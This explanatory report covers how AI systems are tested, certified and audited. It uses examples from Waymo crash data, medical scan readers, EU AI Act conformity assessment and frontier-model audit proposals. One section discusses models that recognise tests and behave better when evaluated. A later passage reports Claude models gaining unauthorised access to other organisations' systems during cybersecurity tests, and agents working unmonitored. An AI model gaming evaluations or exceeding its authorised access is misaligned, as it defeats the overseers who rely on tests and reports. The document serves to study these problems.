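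Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with unreported crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024, and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore both show a large reduction, although both depend on mileage figures from Waymo. Part of the reduction in injuries is because 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody in it.

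Estimates for less common types of crash are much less certain. The institute's researchers counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the margin of error ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. In Waymo's longer record, nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

### New conditions and new versions

The 3/n limit applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a scan reader misses 2% of tumours on scans from new machines and 10% on scans from older ones. If 90% of the test scans come from new machines, its miss rate in the test will be 2.8%. In a hospital where 70% of scans come from older machines, it will be 7.6%. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, existing test cases often do not match the distribution of conditions in use. An assessor who knows the miss rate for each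 type of machine can recalculate the overall miss rate for a particular hospital's mix of machines, much as Waymo weights the human crash rate by district.

Recalculation cannot make up for conditions that a test leaves out. Waymo's crash record covers 271 million miles, all on surface streets in cities with little snow, and it gave little warning of the problems its cars had on freeways. In June 2026, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars driving past ramp-closure signs. California's motor vehicle department barred the company from state freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said that three cars had entered construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic. Waymo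 said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

The limit also applies only to the version that the assessor tested, so strictly the count restarts at zero after every update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would make the estimates less precise, and points out that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the programme as a whole has reduced injuries, but it is weaker evidence about the latest release. A new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without causing a serious-injury crash to show from its own record that it causes them no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this might take a month or two. The same check for deaths would take about twenty times as long.

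A software fix needs testing as much as any other update. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Waymo had told the regulator that the new software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Those incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have had some effect, since the fleet had grown and people may have been watching more closely.

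### Repeated cases and unnoticed failures

Thirty thousand test cases may contain much less information than 30,000 independent ones. Suppose they are 100 scans from each of 300 hospitals. Scans from one hospital share machines, staff and patients, so if the product handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next correctly too. Even if the correlation between results from the same hospital is only 0.05, a standard correction for grouped samples divides the 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. That leaves the equivalent of about 5,000 independent scans, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. A chatbot test has the same weakness if it uses a few hundred questions, each reworded many times.

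An assessor cannot estimate this correlation from a test with no failures, because there is no evidence of whether failures occur in groups. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the least confidence an assessor should have, given what was known before the test. Its examples are safety software for nuclear power plants and autonomous vehicles.

The calculation also holds only if the assessor notices every failure. If the assessor notices only a fraction s of failures, a clean result supports a limit of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n, so noticing half of them doubles the limit. For a scan reader, the answer key may come from radiologists who overlooked some of the small tumours. When the product misses one of those tumours, the assessor counts the result as a success. Checking the key against later diagnoses would catch some of these errors, but the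 assessor would have to wait for those diagnoses.

What counts as a failure also depends on the purpose of the count. Driving past a stopped school bus is plainly a failure, but it doesn't add to Waymo's injury and airbag figures if it causes no collision. The insurance institute's researchers had to judge severity from written descriptions. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all of these descriptions, and some entirely. When a chatbot answers open questions, a person or another model has to decide which answers are bad, and that judge will make mistakes too.

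### Models that recognise tests

A larger test does not help if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour. It cites METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for the view that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers to account.

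Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests and behaves well in all of those, however it would behave in real use. Out of 30,000 cases, the assessor can learn about real use only from the 3,000 that the model mistakes for it. If the model behaves well in those too, the test supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its rate of bad behaviour in real use, which is ten times weaker than it appears. If the model recognises every case, the test gives no limit. In practice, the assessor will not know what percentage of cases the model recognises.

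This error also tends to go in one direction. A model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is, whereas unrepresentative scans can make a product look better or worse than it is. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that benchmarks may underestimate risk for the systems that most need scrutiny. An assessor cannot tell from the test result whether a model that recognised the test behaved as it would elsewhere. The assessor needs other evidence, such as tests that closely imitate real use, records of behaviour after release, or access to the model's internal workings.

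The problem is much more serious for general-purpose models than for a scan reader that only labels images. More varied test scans would expose a scan reader that does well only on images like its training data, but they would not help with a model that could recognize them as a test.

### Test results, outcomes and procedures

A test result describes what a system produces under controlled conditions, while an outcome is what happens to people when the system is in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that trust in AI should depend on outcomes, but that evaluators look almost entirely at test results such as benchmark scores and refusal rates.

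Even a perfect test of an AI system may not show what outcome its use will produce. Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 80 of every 100 tumours, and a scan reader would flag 16 of the 20 they miss. If they accept three-quarters of those flags, the hospital will find 92, provided that the product does not lead them to dismiss any correct findings. If they are too busy to look at the flags, it will still find 80. The product's test result is the same in both cases. Whether patients live longer also depends on how soon they get treatment. A driverless car's software affects outcomes more directly, because its decisions take effect without anyone on board having to accept them.

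Another kind of evidence concerns a company's procedures, such as whether it tests every release, documents its training data and has a named person who can stop a launch. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that audits based on documents cannot keep up with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and may exist only briefly. They propose checking a company's controls continuously. Their framework breaks a claim about responsible use into parts, links each part to evidence such as system logs, and combines the pass-or-fail results into a running assessment. They demonstrated it by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

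Continuous checks would deal with outdated documents, but they would still check only the vendor's controls. A vendor could keep its promise to test every release but use no scans from older machines in those tests. All its controls would pass, but the product could still miss tumours in a hospital that uses such machines.

Procedures matter before release, when there are no outcomes to examine. Waymo uses a safety case to help decide whether a new version is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo later checks this process against the crash record. Good outcomes are a reason to trust the process, and Waymo expects it to give similar results in new areas. The freeway recalls suggest some caution about that expectation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would go further and have independent certifiers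 verify outcomes directly.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers the current version of a system in the conditions where people use it, including conditions that nobody thought to test. It can also supply enough cases to measure rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year would see about two failures. Fifty such hospitals that pooled their records would see about 100 a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

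Incident reports alone do not give a rate, because a rate also depends on how much the system was used. The insurance institute's researchers found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, another robotaxi company, that people might have reported to the police. They could not compare Cruise's crash rate with Waymo's, because only Waymo published the mileage they needed and no national rule requires companies to do so. Reports also depend on the company's candour. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

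This evidence arrives late, partly because somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before there is an incident to report. The information then takes time to reach the public. Waymo's release notes (2025) show that crash data up to June 2025 appeared in the regulator's files in August and in Waymo's own record in September. Independent analysis took much longer. Teoh and colleagues published in July 2026 on crashes up to December 2024, and more than four-fifths of the miles in Waymo's latest record came after that period. The researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that the regulator mark one main report for each crash, standardise the descriptions of damage and require companies to report mileage.

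Most other AI systems have no comparable record. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation and medicines have them. The European Union's AI Act provides for monitoring high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents involving them. The voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace a mandatory reporting system.

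Some errors take longer to discover than others, which can distort early monitoring results. A hospital will identify many of an AI scan reader's false alarms within weeks, when follow-up examinations find nothing, but missed tumours are usually discovered much later. In the first months of monitoring, the product will therefore seem to miss fewer tumours than it does.

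## What a certificate says about an AI system

A certificate condenses evidence from tests, company procedures and monitoring into a single statement. This saves the buyer work but discards most of what the assessor learned. The amount of trust a certificate can support depends on what the assessor examined and how often bad products pass.

### The parts of a certificate

A buyer needs to know six things about a certificate: what it covers, which standard the assessor applied, how the assessor checked, who issued it, when, and what would end it. A one-page certificate from the Digital ID and Authentication Council of Canada (DIACC, 2024) includes most of this information. ATB Ventures received it for meeting the council's privacy criteria for its digital identity service, Oliu, in the role of "Network Facilitator". The certificate is valid from 21 February 2024 to 21 February 2027, subject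 to annual surveillance audits.

This is much narrower than "ATB Ventures is certified" suggests. The certificate concerns privacy, and the service could protect personal data well but still mistake one person for another. The certificate covers only one service in one role. It also omits the assessment method, so a reader can't tell whether the assessors tested the service or only read documents about it.

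A certificate can cover a company's staff rather than its product. *Towards algorithm auditing* suggests that certifiers might also approve a company's "responsible AI officer" or its engineers, much as professional bodies license people in other fields. A hospital could therefore deal with a vendor whose staff are certified but whose scan-reading software has never been examined by anyone outside the company.

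### Certifying a company's management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and monitoring with which it governs its use or development of AI. An assessor checks that the company has these arrangements and follows them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

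ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate for a product that reads scans, and the assessor doesn't have to run the product on any scans. Papakonstantinou and colleagues used public documents to rate ten AI governance instruments on several criteria. They gave ISO/IEC 42001 their top rating for assurance and for covering a system's whole life cycle, but their lowest rating for evidence of its effects on people and for giving buyers a usable signal.

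### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to complete a conformity assessment before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among its examples of high-risk systems.

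Many providers may do this check themselves. Under the Act as published in 2024, a company that sells CV-sorting software reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. No outside assessor takes part, so the mark is not a certificate in the sense used here. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has designated. AI in products that already require outside assessment, including most diagnostic software, goes through the existing procedure, with the Act's requirements added. A buyer can look beside the CE mark for a four-digit number, which identifies the notified body if one took part.

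The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as CV sorting, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest.

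Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The one finished standard covers the company's procedures. Without the others, providers and notified bodies have to work out for themselves how accurate or robust a system must be. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, makers of face recognition systems will also be unable to rely on them to assess their own compliance.

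Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not change those demands. The more immediate consequence for a hospital is that a CE mark on a scan reader bought today is evidence of compliance with medical-device law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

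### Retesting AI agents every quarter

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and harm to society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires technical tests of the product. The certificate lasts a year, and the agent must repeat the tests at least once a quarter.

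Frequent tests shorten the time that a new fault can go unnoticed. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next test is on average 6.5 weeks away with quarterly tests and 26 weeks with yearly ones. No test catches everything, and if each has a 70% chance of revealing the fault, the average delay grows to about 12 weeks with quarterly tests and 48 weeks with yearly ones.

Retesting does little about faults that the tests cannot reveal. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could pass every quarterly retest. Simulated attacks are also not a random sample of what real attackers will try, so an assessor cannot use a run of a thousand failed attacks to set an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed in use.

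### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Suppose that 60 of 100 scan readers are sound, meaning good enough for the hospital's purposes, and that all 100 vendors apply for a certificate. The certifier passes 90% of the sound products and 30% of the unsound ones, so it certifies 54 sound products and 12 unsound ones. The probability that a certified product is sound is 54/66, or 82%. Of the 34 products without a certificate, 6 are sound, or 18%. A hospital that doesn't know which products have certificates should put the probability at 60% for each.

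Now suppose the certifier passes 80% of the unsound products. It certifies 54 sound products and 32 unsound ones, so the probability that a certified product is sound falls to 63%, only three points higher than without the certificate. Vendors of sound products would notice no difference, because nine in ten of those products still pass.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a certified system is sound = odds beforehand × (pass rate of sound systems ÷ pass rate of unsound systems)

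In the stricter version, the odds before certification are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio of pass rates is 3. Multiplying them gives odds of 4.5 to 1 after certification, or a probability of about 82%. In the laxer version, the ratio is only 1.125. If sound and unsound products obtain a certificate equally often, the ratio is 1, and the certificate should not change anyone's estimate of whether a product is sound.

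The result also depends on the market. The following figures all assume that 90% of sound products pass:

| Sound products per 100 | Unsound products that pass | Chance that a certified product is sound | Chance that an uncertified product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 60 | 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 90 | 30% | 96% | 56% |
| 20 | 30% | 43% | 3% |

When only 20 in 100 products are sound, a certified product is still more likely to be unsound than sound, even though the certifier is just as strict. This matters for new kinds of AI product, few of which may be sound. A hospital that learns to rely on a certifier's mark in a mature market may trust it too much when the certifier moves into a new market.

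The 18% figure for uncertified products holds only if every vendor applies. If half apply, and good and bad vendors are equally likely to do so, a certified product still has an 82% chance of being sound. But the share of uncertified products that are sound rises to 49%, because most of them were never submitted for certification. When few vendors seek a certificate, the lack of one is weak evidence against a product.

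A second certificate helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. Another certifier with pass rates of 90% and 30% would raise the probability from 82% to 93% for a product that passed both. If both certifiers relied on the same vendor documents, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second certificate might add almost nothing.

Certificates for the company and the product are more likely to complement each other, because the assessors examine different things. In 2018 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a voluntary scheme called "Turing Certification" that would certify both. According to *AI Certification (2021)*, the scheme has two advantages. The assessment covers more of what determines whether a system is trustworthy, and auditing the company makes it harder for the company to adopt a standard in name only. Australia had not put the proposal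 into effect.

### Faulty products, updates and new uses

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a check of procedures, so a vendor can earn the certificate and still sell a poor scan reader. If, to use invented rates, 90% of vendors with sound products and 80% of those with unsound ones could obtain it, the hospital would be in the 63% case. The true rates are unknown. The certificate is probably more informative about how the vendor will respond once somebody finds a fault. The vendor should have a person who handles complaints and a procedure for correcting the model, so the hospital can reasonably hope for a quicker repair.

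A different problem with certifying the product itself is that the vendor may update the software the next day. Vendors would have a reason to delay fixes if every change ended the certificate, but if no change did, they could submit one version and sell another. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented from the start.

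Frequent small updates can make a certificate out of date. Suppose that a vendor updates its product every two weeks, that each update has a 2% chance of making a sound product unsound, and that no update repairs an unsound one. A product with an 82% chance of being sound at certification would have a 72% chance after six updates, or about three months, and a 48% chance after 26 updates, or a year. The average product's chance would fall from 60% to 35% over that year, so the certified product would still be more likely to be sound than the average one. But a hospital that still assumed 82% would overestimate the certified product's chance of being sound by 34 percentage points.

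Automated retesting can keep up with some of these changes. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme they developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. Its software reruns the technical tests whenever somebody changes the model's code or data. This works for changes the vendor makes, but a hospital buying new scanners would not trigger a retest.

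A product's results can also become less reliable in a new use, even if the product hasn't changed. Suppose that a scan reader detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans, and that its certificate covers patients with symptoms, 20% of whom have cancer. Among 100 such patients, it flags 18 cancers and 8 healthy scans, so 69% of its flags are right. A clinic then uses it to screen the general public, 1% of whom have cancer. Among 1,000 people, it flags 9 cancers and 99 healthy scans, so only 8% of its flags are right. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as the assessor measured, but a radiologist who had learned to trust its flags would now usually be wrong to do so.

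To prevent this, a certificate has to specify the conditions of use. Forster and colleagues borrow the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system can work safely and effectively. They assess reliability separately for ordinary inputs, for inputs with larger disturbances, and for inputs from outside the domain, where the aim is to catch errors. Such a domain is much harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot, since its users may ask it about anything.

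### Pass marks and grades

If a standard allows an AI scan reader to miss up to 10% of tumours, a product that misses 1% gets the same certificate as one that misses 9%. A product that misses 11% gets no certificate, although it is nearly as good as the one that misses 9%. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell certified products apart, and so cannot adjust their trust to how accurate each one is.

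Graded schemes keep more of the information. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI*, set out one such scheme, developed mainly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. An expert gives a system a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions. To reach a level, the system has to meet all of its criteria. The scores apply to a particular task, so the same system may need several sets. The researchers rated an older version of ChatGPT, which used the GPT-4 model, and PhaseNet, a program that picks out the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data:

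| Dimension | ChatGPT, answering questions on nuclear science | PhaseNet, analysing Italian earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| How well its performance is known | 2 | 3 |
| Measurement of bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT scored only 2 for performance because its published results were for science questions in general, and doing well on those does not guarantee good answers about nuclear science. It scored 1 for transparency because its parameters were private. PhaseNet scored 3 for performance because tests on Italian data had shown that it finds about 80% of wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points.

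A program that misses a fifth of what it is looking for can thus score higher than one that is nearly perfect but poorly tested. Steinmetz and colleagues intend this, because the first dimension measures how well people know the system's performance, and users decide whether that performance is good enough. This helps users calibrate their trust, since someone who knows that a product misses 20% of cases can allow for it. But a buyer who sees "performance: level 3 of 4" on a label could easily think it means the system performs well.

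Adding up the scores would give ChatGPT 10 and PhaseNet 8, and would hide that PhaseNet's users have a better idea of how often it is right. Steinmetz and colleagues keep the five scores separate so users can look at the ones that matter for their work. An analyst who monitors compliance with nuclear treaties needs higher levels than a curious student.

Grades also have drawbacks. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria are subjective, so two experts might choose different levels. They also expect developers to use the model to describe their own systems, and a developer's own grade is not outside evidence. It must also be clear whether a grade describes the product, how much is known about the product or, like the assurance levels of an audit, how much confidence the assessor's conclusions deserve.

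### What pilot certifications could not assess

Researchers and companies have tried out certification on real systems. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes an assessment of the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation with a film whose plot changes with the emotions that a camera detects on the viewer's face. The researchers chose this software because it was open-source, well documented and small, with about 15,600 adjustable parameters, compared with billions in large language models. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation.

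The attempt ended without a certificate. The researchers rated four of the catalogue's six risk areas as medium and examined two of those four, reliability and fairness. They judged that the software could meet the reliability requirements with better testing and documentation. It fell well short on fairness because its developers had neither defined which groups to compare nor analysed bias sufficiently. The system is an artwork whose creators never sought certification, so this result is less damning than it sounds.

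The documentation was a bigger obstacle than the technology. The developers had moved on to other work, and no document said which trained model the installation used, so Autischer and colleagues had to assume that it was the standard one and that it recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise. The Fraunhofer catalogue made this worse because it requires assessors to examine only documents, not code. That can help a vendor that wants to keep its code secret, but an assessor who does only what the catalogue requires could certify a program from its description without checking that the two match.

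The scheme of Forster and colleagues focuses more on technical tests. They drew its requirements from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, identified 95 test methods, and tried the workflow on a classifier of skin lesions and a program that detects vehicles on building sites. When they wrote the paper, the scheme had 139 objectives, including 62 for human oversight, 2 for safety, and none for fairness or privacy, which they planned to add. A skin-lesion classifier that does worse on dark skin might therefore pass unless the reliability tests happened to reveal the difference.

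Both projects had trouble with fairness, and more thorough work by the assessors alone would not have solved it. Forster and colleagues point out that no measure of fairness is universally accepted, so an assessor first has to choose one. They also expect large language models to be difficult to certify, because their behaviour depends heavily on context and judgements of their answers are partly subjective.

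A Canadian pilot assessed both a company and one of its products. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the accounting firm Ernst & Young compared the management of ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, with a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The hardest part was establishing whether the bank's list of its AI models was complete. Staff outside the usual technical teams may build their own models or download free ones, and other models come inside software the bank buys from vendors. The management system doesn't cover models missing from the list, and the assessor may never learn that they exist.

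The assessors also had to discuss what the draft meant by "organization" and "bias", and the bank was not always sure which evidence was compulsory. It was unclear how to judge a company that manages older kinds of AI well but has less experience with generative AI. A single certificate for the whole company would not show that difference.

Some evidence suggests that the process improved the bank's management of AI. The bank completed the Canadian government's questionnaire on the impact of algorithms before and after the assessment, and its score for reducing risks went up. But with one bank and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the standard. Ernst & Young had turned the draft's requirements into specific steps for the bank, which certifiers would not normally do. The higher score also does not show that customers were better off.

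The pilot assessed a program that suggests to bank staff what to discuss next with a customer. The RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes how the non-profit institute adapted its questions to the program, reviewed the bank's answers and documents, and scored them. Fairly AI, another company, helped test some of the controls. The program received a provisional certificate. The institute had no formal auditor on the project, according to the Standards Council of Canada, and the bank was a member of the institute. That may be acceptable for a trial of the questions, but a buyer would want the assessor to be more independent of the client.

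*Context-specific certification of AI systems*, a 2025 article that also describes a pilot in the financial industry, presents third-party certification of individual systems as an interim solution while legislation catches up. The pilots suggest that certification would not be quick. The Canadian council found that even medium-sized and large companies with mature procedures may need considerable effort to gather their documents and prove that they comply.

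### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think such schemes certify the wrong thing. In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, they propose that independent certifiers verify what a system does for the people it affects. None of the ten instruments they reviewed requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. A product could meet ISO/IEC 42001, pass the AI Act's conformity assessment and follow the main American guidance on AI risk without being of any measurable use.

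Their argument is partly economic. Buyers who can't tell careful companies from those that only claim to be careful will discount every company's claims, so being careful doesn't pay. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to people who might sue it, a risk it can avoid by staying silent. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital investors, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors could agree with that statement without having to act on it.

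The proposed certificate would have tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger proof of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take the idea from medicine, where randomised trials count for more than expert opinion, and from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building can earn one of LEED's four levels without doing well on every criterion. In an AI certificate, the same approach could let good marks for transparency make up for poor safety, so the proposal also includes a minimum standard for risk.

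One objection is that companies lack the means to measure outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already produce much of the evidence, and that certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. This is a good answer for the lowest tier, but most of the evidence they list consists of test results and internal documents, which they criticise other schemes for relying on. The lowest tier would therefore not certify outcomes, and the higher tiers depend on measures of benefit that Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit are still immature.

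Outcomes are also hard to attribute to a product because they depend on what staff do with its output. A certificate based on results from a hospital that acts on an AI scan reader's flags would mislead a hospital that ignores them. The certifier would have to state where the benefit occurred and how staff used the product, and compare the results with those of similar hospitals that did not use it. A new product has no outcomes yet, so its first buyers would still have to rely on tests and procedures.

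Another objection is that law is a better instrument than a voluntary certificate because it has democratic authority and can compel compliance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see the two as complementary, with law setting minimum requirements, standards turning them into specifications, and certifiers checking compliance and rewarding those who do more. They add that certifiers can start work while legislators are still deliberating. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives this point some support, although late technical standards caused part of that delay, and certifiers need standards too. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that combines the two approaches through a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives.

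Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the most practical objection to outcome certificates is that buyers may not care about them, because they often choose by price, convenience or brand. They point to SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data, which no law requires but which spread because large customers began to demand it from their suppliers. They want purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks to create similar demand for outcome certificates. However, SOC 2 doesn't measure benefit to anyone, so its success shows that buyers can make a certificate matter commercially whether or not it measures the right thing.

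## Audits with access to inside information

Most certifiers depend heavily on what a company chooses to show them. That may be enough for an AI system that reads medical scans, which a hospital can also test on its own scans. It is a weaker basis for trusting the most capable general-purpose models, because much of what makes them safe or unsafe happens inside the few companies that build them. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters depends on how the developer trained the model, how well it protects the model from theft and tampering, and whether anyone monitors the model when the developer's own staff use it.

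Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine these matters with access to information the public never sees. They define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released, and a test of one component can give a false picture of the rest.

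### Why publication may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot produce calibrated trust in frontier systems. Developers have good reasons to keep some facts secret, since a full account of how they trained a model would help competitors, and a list of the attacks that get past its safeguards would help attackers. The facts they do publish often take expertise to interpret. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, readers can learn little from the figure unless they know who wrote the requests, how hard they tried, and whether the result carries over to ordinary use. The developer also profits when readers feel reassured, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has softened or omitted a bad result.

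Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, gets five bad results and publishes only the other 15. Every published figure is true, but a reader cannot distinguish this developer from one that ran 15 tests and did well on all of them, so the five failures cannot lower the reader's trust. An auditor who sees the log of every test can tell the two developers apart.

When a frontier developer doesn't disclose something, its silence is hard to interpret, because it has trade secrets and security to protect. Silence would be informative if companies had no reason to withhold good results and all readers treated gaps in disclosure as bad news. Companies with good results would then publish them to escape suspicion, and only those with bad results would stay silent.

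Companies in other industries show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists who try to break into their networks, under agreed terms. Outsiders rely on the auditors' conclusions without seeing the material. In AI, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors still use public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

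Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more demand for audits. Their argument may still be right, but there is a serious alternative.

### The case for public disclosure

With an audit, outsiders have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, because the auditor's evidence remains secret. Anyone can read a published document, including critics the company would never have let in, and they can return to it years later when they know more.

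Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a report in August 2026 on the risks of its own systems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts its length at 186 pages. Most news coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused instead on an admission in a later chapter that filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picked out several other admissions, including a case where AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An auditor hired to examine only the risk whose estimate was raised would have had no reason to look at the filters,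 but thousands of readers can cover different parts of a public report without anyone deciding in advance where to look.

Confidential review can also hide the standard a reviewer applies. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the US government would not publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only the companies that might take part would know the details. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to release the framework. While it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passes has met a demanding standard or a trivial one.

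These are good reasons to publish a great deal, but disclosure still depends on the company's candour. Anthropic chose to reveal that its filters had been off, and another company might have kept quiet. A company also cannot disclose what it has not found. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

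The July disclosure was therefore incomplete, though apparently nobody meant to hide anything. Anthropic's staff, not METR's, found the missing transcripts, but they did so because an outsider had asked for material.

Outside reviewers can also improve public reports. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on whether AI could dangerously automate research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

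Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. They do not want audits to replace publication. The harder disagreement is over how much the public should accept on an auditor's word when the best evidence is also the most confidential.

### Four levels of assurance

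Audits differ greatly in how much the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level describes the audit, not the company, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit while a competitor did well in an AAL-1 audit.

The levels are easiest to compare by following a single claim through them. Suppose that a developer says it monitors everything its newest model does for its own staff. (The details of this example are invented to illustrate the scale.)

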